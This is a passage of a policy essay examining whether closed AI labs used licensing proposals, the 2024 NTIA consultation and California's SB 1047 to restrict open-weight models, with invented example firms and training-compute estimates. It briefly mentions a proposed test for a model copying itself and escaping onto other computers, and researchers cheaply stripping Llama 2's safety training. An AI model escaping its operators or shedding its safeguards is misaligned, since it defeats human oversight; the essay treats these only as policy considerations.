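A licensing law bans an activity unless an agency permits it, case by case. At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a reactor without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under a similar law for AI, a developer planning a model above some threshold would apply to the agency, either before training it or before releasing it. The agency would review test results, perhaps with outside auditors, and then grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse, which would make releasing the model illegal. The agency could also withdraw a licence if the model later proved dangerous.

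Revoking a licence affects open and closed models very differently. Suppose Northgate and Fieldstone, the invented seller and publisher from the first section, both hold licences, and a year later someone finds that both models can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The agency revokes both licences. Northgate switches off its API that afternoon. Fieldstone takes down its download page, but thousands of people still have the file. An agency that foresaw this would want to be far more certain that Fieldstone's model was safe before licensing it, and a cautious agency might never be certain enough to license it.

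A licensing law could still allow open release above the threshold. The agency could treat publication as a single, irreversible decision and test the model accordingly, including after fine-tuning to remove its refusals. Whether the law allowed this would matter a great deal to open developers.

### Altman's testimony and written answers

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, shows that Altman's request became firmer under questioning. In his opening statement he said only that the government "might consider" licences and tests for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. When Graham then asked whether such tools should be licensed, Altman replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He also agreed that the licensing agency should be able to revoke a licence. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed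 a new agency to issue licences, tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.

Altman's remarks on open source all came in replies to senators. When Jon Ossoff asked what a law should cover, Altman said it should not hold back small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, though it would have to change over time and might go down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. He later told Peter Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google, but added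 that open-source projects would still have to comply with some rules because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

Altman's carve-out would have exempted open models because they were weaker, so an open model above the threshold would have needed a licence like any other. The carve-out's scope was also unclear. Altman told Mazie Hirono that licences were not meant for what models could do at the time, but his persuasion test, read literally, might have covered ChatGPT and any open model that wrote as fluently. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, had already cited research in which language models changed users' views. Altman had warned Ossoff that he was answering off the cuff, so his examples should not be treated as a draft law.

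Five weeks later, in written answers dated 22 June (*Questions for the Record*), Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". Licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt "state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards". He still did not define the models, and he left open how to avoid burdening smaller firms unduly. He did not address open-weight models, but developers who publish their weights could not comply if "security" included keeping the weights from leaking.

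OpenAI had already put the carve-out in writing elsewhere. Six days after the hearing, its post *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect and audit the most advanced AI projects and restrict them if necessary. OpenAI also argued in the post that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

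At the hearing, Altman came closest to arguing against open weights when he made the case for OpenAI's API. Cory Booker had asked him about the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman saw some benefit in having few developers at the frontier, because officials would have fewer to watch, though he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. He said the API was how AI was "being democratized right now" and that it let OpenAI put safeguards in place, but he did not ask for any rule on that basis.

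### Amodei asks for tests

Dario Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) focuses mainly on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply the hard-to-find steps in making one. Models at the time could supply some steps, but unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that future models would supply all of them within two to three years. He wanted new models to pass safety tests during development and again before release, but he did not ask for licences. He suggested that NIST, the federal agency for measurement standards, oversee the process.

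Failing a mandatory test has the same effect on a developer as being refused a licence. In his prepared testimony, Amodei mentioned open-source models only once, saying that bad actors could repurpose them if powerful enough ones became available. Two of his other proposals could have affected open developers more. He introduced the tests as a regime for "new and more powerful models", but later suggested that legislation could mandate them "for all models", which read literally includes a university's. He also warned that trained models could leave the country through cybertheft or "uncontrolled release", and wanted frontier developers to meet stringent cybersecurity standards for storing them. A law that required every frontier developer to store its weights securely would forbid publishing them. Amodei did not draw that conclusion, and by "uncontrolled release" he may have meant only leaks.

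Amodei's replies that afternoon make the broader meaning more likely. The U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, shows that the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, raised open source near the end and mentioned Llama, whose second version Meta had released a week earlier. Amodei answered that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and that he wasn't sure he objected to them. He saw room for small and medium-sized open models. But he thought the growth of open models was heading down "a very dangerous path", because a developer that releases a model "in an uncontrolled manner" can no longer change it or cut off a user.

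His spoken answer was more lenient towards small models than his written text, and more pointed about large ones. He also left developers of open models a way to comply. He said there might be ways to publish a model that make its guardrails harder to remove, and that Congress should challenge advocates of open release to find them. This would leave publishers to solve the problem, but it suggests he did not simply want them gone.

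The only witness to request a direct restriction that day was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian academic and pioneer of the field who did not represent an AI company. He told Blumenthal that one immediate fix was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models" and that governments could act on it. Later, he asked for careful evaluation before future releases and repeated a colleague's comparison with publishing the software for nuclear bombs. Amodei said he strongly shared Bengio's view "here", then gave the more qualified answer described above. That is weak evidence that he supported a halt.

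### Microsoft wants licences and Google doesn't want a new regulator

Microsoft published the most detailed plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, nine days after Altman's hearing. It proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Developers would notify the government of large training runs, assess the risks and test extensively before release. Data-centre operators would have to meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity. Microsoft also wanted developers of the most powerful models to know which cloud their models were running on, an idea it borrowed from the rule that banks must know their customers.

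As written, this would have been harder on open weights than anything Altman proposed. Fieldstone can test its model before release, but it doesn't know whose computers the model ends up on. The blueprint would have applied the same requirements to open and closed models, with a threshold above the ordinary models of the time. But Microsoft was unusually well placed to meet those requirements, because it rents out data centres and its size would have helped it get them licensed.

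In June 2023 the labs answered an NTIA consultation on AI accountability, held a year before the one on open weights. OpenAI repeated its support for licensing future, highly capable models. Anthropic asked for more money for NIST and a way to tell the government about large training runs in advance. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and preferred what it called a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which NIST would advise the agencies that already regulate banking, medicine and other sectors. IBM's privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, had likewise told Graham in May that she did not think a new agency was necessary.

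These positions don't suggest a joint plan. If licensing had been an obvious way to shut out open competitors, Google would have had as much reason as OpenAI to support it. The companies' different positions fit their existing businesses at least as well as they fit an effort to exclude competitors. Google already dealt with regulators in many industries and had little to gain from a new one.

### How a threshold catches up with open models

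None of the labs gave Congress a specific compute threshold for licensing in 2023. A plausible one would have required a licence for any model trained with more compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

Llama 2, the strongest open model when Amodei testified, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations by the rule of thumb from the previous section, or about 1/24 of the threshold. Every open model published in 2023 would have been exempt.

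Amodei's testimony contained the figures needed to predict how long that would last. He told the Senate that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year and that chip speed was doubling every one to two years. Together, these trends would multiply training compute by 2.8 to 10 each year, closing a 24-fold gap in seventeen months to three years. Meta closed it in twelve months with Llama 3.1, published in July 2024. The model had 405 billion weights and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly double the imagined threshold, so Meta would have needed a licence to publish it.

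Developers' compute grows, and better algorithms also let them reach the same ability with less of it. Amodei estimated that gain at about a factor of two a year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match GPT-4 with an eighth of the compute, or 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, is an example. It has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for any one token, so training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is well below the imagined threshold, although the model is much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023.

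This is why Altman said that a compute threshold might have to go down. If Congress had lowered it as algorithms improved, it would have covered Kimi K2 as well. The capability threshold he preferred would have done so without any amendment. A law requiring a licence for any model better than GPT-4 would have covered no open models in the summer of 2023 but all the leading ones by 2026. These include Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* describes as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A US law would not have stopped a company in Beijing from publishing its models, so it would have restricted American publishers such as Meta the most.

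Altman's written answers suggest a more generous threshold. He described the models he wanted to license as likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". Such a threshold would rise whenever a stronger model was shown to be safe, so an open developer a year behind the frontier would need a licence only if it caught up. This would protect open models from an outdated threshold, but it would also limit the unlicensed part of the market to second-best products. In 2024 OpenAI turned to another measure, the cost of training.

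### Who would have gained

Marcus, who testified alongside Altman, supported a licensing agency but warned, as critics did, that it could lead to regulatory capture, with rules that "keep out the little players". Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, expected the companies to end up controlling any agency set up to oversee them, and preferred to let people sue the companies.

Some of Altman's answers support their worry. He said the company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, and that he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used. A law based on those standards would have added little to OpenAI's costs, but a new competitor would have had to hire specialists and hold back a finished product for months. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send him recommendations.

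The labs replied that the cost of training already kept most companies from building frontier models. Altman told Booker that few could train them "just because of the resources required". Amodei pointed out that the large open models came from companies spending tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and he thought such companies should have different obligations from small developers. Companies with budgets that large could probably afford the tests too.

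The promises to spare small developers were a fair answer about who would have had to apply for a licence, but they would not have helped people who use open models. A ten-person company would never have needed a licence for a small model of its own, though it might have built its product on a large model downloaded free from Meta. If Meta could no longer publish its best models, the company would have had to use an older one or rent from a closed lab.

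The evidence that OpenAI aimed its proposal at open models is weak. No open model was near the frontier in May 2023, and the first company to need a licence would probably have been OpenAI. A company trying to stop Llama would have asked for a much lower threshold. It would also have been taking an odd risk by asking for an agency that could, as Graham put it, take it out of business. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI and Microsoft proposed rules for future models without explaining how anyone could legally publish the weights of one. That question was hypothetical in 2023, and both companies could ignore it.

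### Congress passes nothing and Altman changes his mind

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license advanced models. They gave GPT-4 as an example, so the law would have covered a model already on sale. Altman had told Hirono that this was not his aim. Congress did not enact the framework. President Biden's executive order that October required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but did not require them to get permission before releasing those models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

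Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 with a different message. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that American AI should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes him and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as urging a hands-off approach, and calls the hearing a notable shift for some of the industry's leaders. Amodei has kept closer to his original request, and was still calling for mandatory tests in July 2026.

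The timing of Altman's change is evidence against the idea that OpenAI sought licensing to hold back open-weight models. Four months before the 2025 hearing, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best on many tests of reasoning. A licence requirement would have been far more useful against open competitors by the time of the hearing than in 2023, yet OpenAI was no longer asking for one. It may have judged that the new administration would never agree. But if OpenAI dropped the request as soon as the government lost interest in regulating, it was probably not relying on licensing to hold off its competitors.

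## Comments to the 2024 US consultation on open-weight models

The executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 also required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models and advise the president on what to do about them. NTIA, part of the department, opened the consultation in February 2024. It is a good test of the accusation against the closed labs because a government agency asked them directly whether to restrict models that compete with theirs.

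### What NTIA asked

The order covered what it called dual-use foundation models, a narrower class than open-weight models in general. A model counted if it had at least tens of billions of weights, worked across many kinds of task, and was good at something that seriously threatened security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model that could easily be modified to become good at such a task also counted, even if its developer had added safeguards. NTIA also invited comments on smaller models.

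The notice contained nine questions with dozens of parts. A lab that wanted restrictions could easily have asked for them in response to several of these. NTIA asked what legal or security measures could reliably prevent weights from becoming widely available, whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, and whether some people or organisations should have no access to open models. It also asked whether hosting services such as Hugging Face should carry models that fail safety standards, and what role the government should play in "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights".

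Other questions dealt with competition, and NTIA had written in the notice that leaving foundation models in the hands of a few organisations might hold back innovation. The agency's concern about market power may have discouraged some labs from asking for restrictions.

Comments were due by 27 March 2024. NTIA later counted 332, while the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, put the number at 362. Neither has explained the difference. The Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises several dozen of the comments, and NTIA quoted many more in the endnotes to its own report.

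### OpenAI supports both kinds of release

OpenAI (2024) filed its comment on the day of the deadline. It began by describing how the company had released its earlier models. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. A year later it offered the much more capable GPT-3 only through an API. The comment quoted the reasons OpenAI had given at the time. The first was commercial, as selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that an API let the company respond to misuse, which made it "inherently safer" than a release nobody could adjust later.

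OpenAI then said that open weights let academics study the inside of a model, let organisations run one on their own devices, and let users adapt it in ways the developer never thought of. It mentioned the weights it had published, including those of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It concluded that open releases and API releases were both useful and that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both".

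This is explicit support for open release, though it required little sacrifice from OpenAI. The company had not published the weights of a language model for more than four years, and neither CLIP nor Whisper could replace ChatGPT. The rest of the comment is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted, because it deals with models that could replace ChatGPT.

### The hackers OpenAI cut off

To show what a closed model makes possible, OpenAI described how it and Microsoft had recently detected, studied and disrupted the activity of several hacking groups linked to foreign governments. The groups had been using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible if it had published the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through the company.

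NTIA responded to the argument in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It pointed out that these hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available, so adversaries might keep using closed models regardless of what happened to open ones.

The benefit of removing a hostile user depends on what other models that user can get. Meta had published Llama 2 in July 2023, so a hacker whom OpenAI removed in early 2024 could download it instead. The hacker would lose only the difference in quality between GPT-4 and the best open model. Stanford HAI had urged NTIA to make this comparison, which it called marginal risk.

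The commenters disagreed about how far open models were behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, a non-profit that favoured restrictions, estimated the gap at about eighteen months. Unlearn.AI, a company, thought an open model took six months to a year to match one of OpenAI's. Stability AI calculated that Llama 2 had caught up with GPT-3.5 in about eight months. Meta told NTIA that nobody could give a general estimate. If Stability AI was right, a hacker banned from a closed model could still use an open one roughly eight months behind it, so the ban would have some value but would not keep the technology from them.

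NTIA's reply also has a weakness, because some attackers do use open models. NTIA itself cited a report that Llama 2 may have helped criminals steal employees' login details. OpenAI did not estimate how much the state-linked hackers had gained from its models or lost when it cut off their access. It offered the episode as a reason for its own choice, and didn't use it to ask for anything or to argue that models as capable as GPT-4 should stay behind an API.

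### A safety check for the most expensive models

OpenAI proposed one standard for other developers. If a model costs on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, its developer should assess whether it could cause a catastrophe and, if the risk is high, reduce it before release. OpenAI wrote that this made sense whether the developer planned to publish the weights or offer an API. It asked for no such assessment of cheaper models, which it considered much less likely to be dangerous, even allowing for better ways to modify them.

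It also argued that assessment could take a substantial part of a cheap model's budget and deter people from building models at all, whereas it takes only a small fraction of the budget for a very expensive model. The figures below are invented. Northgate and Fieldstone are the imaginary seller and publisher from earlier sections.

| Developer | Training budget | Cost of assessment | Share of budget |
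|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate, which sells access to a large model | $300 million | $3 million | 1% |
| Fieldstone, which publishes the weights of a large model | $300 million | $5 million, including tests of modified versions | 1.7% |
| A start-up with a small model | $5 million | $3 million | 60% |

The start-up pays as much as Northgate because most of the money goes on specialists, and a biologist's time costs the same whatever the size of the model. A simpler assessment for $500,000 would still take a tenth of the start-up's budget. Fieldstone pays more than Northgate, but the difference would hardly stop a company that can spend $300 million on training. OpenAI's argument for sparing small developers is therefore fair, and the price of the tests would not have driven out large open-weight developers.

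OpenAI set the cost threshold very high. Its best model of 2023, GPT-4, might have fallen below it, since NTIA put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million. No open model was clearly above the threshold in March 2024. Even Llama 3.1, which Meta published four months later, might have fallen below it. Training Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. On a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that would take about 26 million chip-hours and cost $53 million. The same calculation for Kimi K2 gives about $4 million. These estimates leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which OpenAI's phrase "significant resources to create" might include. Adding them could put Llama 3.1 above the threshold, but Kimi K2 would still be far below it.

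Over time, a cost threshold also works differently from the compute and capability thresholds that the labs discussed in 2023. NTIA cites a rule of thumb from the former head of the AI company Mosaic, who estimated that the cost of building a model of a given ability falls by three-quarters every year. At that rate, a model that cost $400 million in 2024 would cost $100 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. A developer two years behind the frontier could then publish an equally capable model without having to assess it. A capability threshold, which OpenAI preferred in 2023, would still cover that developer.

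Most open-weight developers would have welcomed OpenAI's threshold. They tend to follow the frontier at lower cost, and the threshold exempted developers who built their models cheaply, so it would have been a poor way to burden these competitors. The one open-weight developer likely to reach it soon was Meta, which NTIA expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024. But the threshold would also have covered OpenAI and Google, and Meta would only have had to assess its model before releasing it, which weakens any suspicion that OpenAI was targeting its richest open-weight competitor.

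The threshold is harder to defend on safety grounds. NTIA noted that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests less than a year later, so size and cost are poor guides to ability. Some dangerous models may also be small and cheap. Evo, a model that works with DNA, has about 7 billion weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that within a month of Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect people. NTIA thought officials should consider sufficiently capable biological tools whatever their size, while OpenAI's comment would have exempted all the small, cheap ones.

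The best-documented harm from open weights at the time also came from small models. People were using versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of children and of real adults who had not consented. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million weights. NTIA concluded that open models had increased this risk beyond what closed models and older technology already allowed, a finding it made about very few other dangers. OpenAI sold a competing closed image generator, DALL-E, so it had a commercial reason to raise the subject. It also had plenty of evidence to use, but it wrote only about catastrophic risks.

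### A recommendation without a law

OpenAI wrote that developers "should" assess expensive models but did not ask NTIA to require this. It praised the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing models, and advised that any policy be flexible. It did not mention licences, which Altman had asked the Senate for ten months earlier. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may have thought licensing was a matter for Congress. Either way, it did not take up the government's direct invitation to repeat the request where it would have affected open weights most.

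The standard would have required OpenAI to change almost nothing, since it described the company's own practice. Under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules, OpenAI rates each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act on its own. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model rated high or critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to medium. This fits what a former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues in an interview, that large companies like their existing practices to become rules for everyone. But a company hoping for that advantage would normally want the rule to be compulsory.

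OpenAI also told NTIA that the evidence for catastrophic risks was not yet sufficient, though it could not rule them out, and that its tests had found no significant marginal risk from GPT-4 in biology. It wrote that even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. These statements undercut any case for restricting the open models of 2024, which were weaker than GPT-4.

### Testing a model that strangers will modify

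OpenAI added two considerations that apply only to open weights, one of which was that tests should cover what a malicious user could do to the model after release, including fine-tuning. The developer of a closed model can test the version it sells and block harmful fine-tuning through the API, but a test of an open model's original version may reveal little about the versions in circulation. NTIA cites researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model for under $200 without making it less capable.

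This is a different requirement for open developers, and a reasonable one, because it measures the risk that publication creates. OpenAI asked for tests of a "reasonable range" of modifications, which matters because nobody can test them all. Fine-tuning methods will improve after the weights are released, and without that limit a strict official could always ask for one more experiment. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it applied the standard to itself by testing versions it had deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous.

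OpenAI also said that open developers may be unable to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as filters, because anyone with the weights can run the model without them. A duty to test models and then mitigate their risks is therefore harder for open developers to meet. OpenAI acknowledged this problem, which it and Microsoft had ignored when they proposed licences in 2023. It wrote that the difference had limited consequences for current models, but that if scientists established that a future model would pose severe risks if released, the way to reduce those risks might be to make the outside world more resilient.

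OpenAI gave examples of ways to prepare for dangerous models. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could get early access to a new model and use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Companies that make DNA to order could screen the sequences their customers request, and public health agencies could get better at spotting outbreaks. The developer of a dangerous model could warn those at risk before releasing it widely, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until someone has fixed it. OpenAI thought these preparations necessary in any case, because the abilities of frontier models would eventually spread to everyone.

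That last argument implies that restricting weights would only buy time. OpenAI wrote that governments should prepare for the release of a model with severe risks. A company that wanted to ban open models would have written that such a model must stay closed.

OpenAI's comment said the developer of a high-risk model should put "appropriate mitigations" in place before releasing it, but didn't say whether these could include measures taken by others, such as better DNA screening. If they could, Fieldstone could publish a risky model once the screening was good enough. If only the developer's own measures counted, Fieldstone could never publish it, since users can remove any safeguards it adds. Even under the first reading, Fieldstone would depend on laboratories and hospitals it doesn't control, while Northgate could start selling access as soon as its filters worked. A law based on the second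 reading would ban open weights for high-risk models. OpenAI didn't propose such a law, but a regulator could have based one on its comment.

### Google, Microsoft and the missing Anthropic

Google, which had released its open-weight Gemma models the month before the deadline, introduced itself in its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) as one of a handful of companies that had released both leading closed models and open-weight ones. In a passage that NTIA quotes, it preferred to treat openness as a scale rather than a choice between open and closed. Google credited open models with helping researchers reduce gender bias in BERT, an earlier Google model. It called the benefits of open models "profound" but warned that the models might accelerate harms such as deepfakes, disinformation and "malicious services".

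According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, Google recommended a rigorous assessment of both benefits and risks. Neither that summary nor any passage NTIA quotes contains a request to limit open weights. This position suited Google, which was promoting its open-weight Gemma models while selling access to Gemini. Treating openness as a scale let a firm that published only its smaller models still present itself as an open developer.

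Microsoft had moved a long way from its 2023 licensing blueprint. It told NTIA to base assessments on marginal risk, the measure most open-source advocates favoured. According to the Open Source Initiative, it also called for a healthy and responsible open-source ecosystem and for officials to consult open-source developers about how any policy would affect them. Microsoft warned that safeguards will sometimes fail, but one of its two examples, the theft of an advanced model by a foreign state, is mainly a danger to closed models.

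Two organisations close to Microsoft were blunter. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, wrote that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions on open release, and the trade association BSA asked NTIA to avoid restricting open models. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to tolerate open models, since it earns money from its cloud computers whether the models running on them are open or closed. When it began offering Llama 2 to cloud customers in July 2023, a spokesperson told Reuters that a choice of models would help make Microsoft's cloud the place developers go for AI work.

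It is unclear whether Anthropic commented. NTIA's report has 286 endnotes, many of them quoting several submissions, but they cite Anthropic only once, for the safety policy on its website. The Open Source Initiative's list omits Anthropic, but it also omits OpenAI, which certainly commented. A submission from Anthropic could still be among the hundreds that neither organisation mentions. If Anthropic did not comment, it missed the most obvious official opportunity that year to press for limits on open weights. Amodei's Senate testimony from the previous summer is the nearest evidence of what Anthropic might have written.

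### Who did ask for restrictions

In its comment, the venture capital firm a16z told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, and of calls to treat them differently from closed ones, especially when these came from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". The firm had its own stake in the outcome because it had led an investment in the French open-weight developer Mistral a few months earlier, and many start-ups of the kind it funds build their products on free models.

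a16z's charge does not match what OpenAI filed. OpenAI proposed the same assessment for open and closed models and gave specific reasons for testing modified versions of open ones. Its claims about risk were specific and not especially alarming. The charge fits Altman's and Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposals better, although those also covered closed models. It could be true of private conversations in 2024, but a16z would have needed other evidence to show that.

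The firm's arguments about competition are stronger than its account of motives, because they hold whatever the closed labs intended. It wrote that open models let companies take part in AI without permission from a few gatekeepers. It also argued that widespread dependence on a handful of closed models is dangerous, because one compromised model could cause failures in many places at once.

Meta, which had the most to lose from restrictions, argued that American open models served the national interest and asked for common standards for assessing risk. It wanted NTIA to compare open models with both closed models and older technology. Microsoft made almost the same recommendation. Databricks, a software company that publishes its own models, went further than Meta and opposed limits on open weights even for the most advanced models. It wanted regulation to focus on whoever deploys a model,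 much as Google and Microsoft had in Brussels.

The clearest request for a direct restriction came from the Center for AI Policy, which did not sell AI models. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended that the government get better at predicting when highly capable AI might arrive and prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

Others outside the industry proposed milder restrictions. Anthony Barrett, commenting as an individual, said developers should first offer a model through controlled access and publish its weights only if no substantial harm appeared. The Johns Hopkins centre did not want export controls on models yet, but it wanted the government to have them ready in case open models became dangerous enough in biology to need them. As at the Senate hearing of July 2023, the clearest requests to restrict open weights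 came from outside the labs.

The pattern does not fully clear the labs, because a lab could leave the unpopular request for restrictions to others and benefit if it succeeded. But the non-profits and academics had their own reasons for wanting restrictions, and their comments show that people with nothing to sell could find the safety argument convincing. This makes it harder to treat the argument as invented for commercial gain.

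### NTIA decides against restrictions

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It considered three policies: restricting the weights of dual-use foundation models, monitoring the risks and preparing to act, and leaving openness alone or actively promoting it. NTIA chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence did not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

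NTIA based its reasoning on marginal risk, which it defined more strictly than most commenters had. A risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater for large, capable models than for smaller ones or for tools such as search engines. It also had to come from models not yet released, because no policy could recall weights already in circulation. Few risks could meet all three conditions on the evidence available in 2024. NTIA admitted that waiting for better evidence might mean getting proof of a danger only after someone had released the dangerous model.

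To reduce that problem, it proposed using closed models as an early warning. The government would track how long open models took to match the leading closed ones, a period NTIA called the "policymaking runway". If a closed model became able to do something dangerous, officials would have roughly that long to decide whether to stop open developers from releasing models with the same ability.

An appendix gives NTIA's example of how a decision might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. In this example, if someone with a master's degree could do it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider limiting access to either that class of model or the materials. If the task still required a doctorate, the government would limit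 only the materials. If an ordinary person could do it and the law already controlled the supplier heavily, the government would limit the models. NTIA did not intend these as real thresholds, but they show that it saw restrictions on weights as one of several tools.

NTIA cited OpenAI's comment on how uncertain future risks were, and some of its recommendations matched what OpenAI had argued for. It recommended measures outside the model where these would work better, such as stronger defences in the systems attackers might target. It also wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before anyone published their weights. These recommendations cannot safely be credited to OpenAI, since many others had made similar points and the executive order already promoted DNA screening, another measure outside the model.

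NTIA did not adopt the cost threshold. It listed ten factors that officials might use to decide which models deserved attention. These included computing power, training data, tested abilities and number of users, but not the cost of building the model. NTIA also declined to treat the episode OpenAI had cited, involving state-linked hackers, as evidence that closed models kept such people out.

On competition, NTIA cited a16z but ignored its charge about the labs' motives. It expected open weights to help smaller companies build products, but doubted they would do much to reduce the dominance of the few firms able to train the largest models. It quoted staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, who thought open-weight models could increase competition and reduce costs. But it warned that a company can also gain market power by giving its model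 away, getting people used to it, benefiting from their unpaid improvements and later charging for related services. Companies that publish their models can therefore have commercial motives, just as those that sell access can.

The consultation was about open-weight models, but the strongest new obligation that NTIA recommended would have fallen on the closed labs. NTIA expected open models to soon match what closed ones could do, so it wanted the government to encourage outside audits of certain closed models and to require them where it had the legal authority. The main candidates were models more capable than the best open ones, which in July 2024 meant those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. NTIA could only advise the president, and six months later President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report.

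## Letters on state AI safety bills, 2024–2026

State legislatures, unlike NTIA, can pass laws. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California safety bill for the largest AI models. Its opponents predicted that companies would stop publishing such models if it passed. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* predicted that the bill would gradually phase out open-source models, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill favoured closed ones. If they were right, closed labs that wanted to be rid of open competitors had a reason to support the bill. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft opposed it, and Anthropic refused to support it without large changes.

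### What SB 1047 meant for open weights

The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said the compute threshold was roughly ten times what any existing model had used. Llama 3.1, which Meta published the following month, used a little over a third of the threshold amount. But Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that Meta's next generation could easily exceed it. An earlier version of the bill would also have covered models below the compute threshold that performed as well as a 2024 model that met it. Wiener dropped that clause and added the cost condition, so the bill would not have covered cheap, efficient models such as Kimi K2.

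Developers also had to be able to shut down a covered model. Open-source developers feared they would have to build a shutdown switch into every copy they gave away. Amendments in June limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, which largely resolved the objection before the labs wrote their main letters.

The rule on modified copies was a more serious problem. The June text prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a copy modified by someone else, could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. The original developer remained responsible for a modified copy unless the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute needed to train a model at the threshold. A later text, in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure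 Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million before responsibility passed to whoever did it.

The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of so many possible versions. It noted that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens. The original developer of a model just over the threshold, trained on 13 trillion tokens, would have been responsible for fine-tuning on up to 3.9 trillion tokens, almost twenty million times as many. Understanding AI concluded that the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private. It compared the rule to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would turn a truck into a bomb. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, replied that if SB 1047 stopped a release, somebody ought to have stopped it anyway.

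### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft oppose the bill

OpenAI sent Wiener its letter of opposition on 21 August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). It mainly argued that federal agencies should handle biological, chemical and nuclear risks because these are national security matters, and that states competing for the same few experts would weaken the whole effort. OpenAI also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. It supported the aim of safe frontier models and named federal bills it preferred, including one that would give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing.

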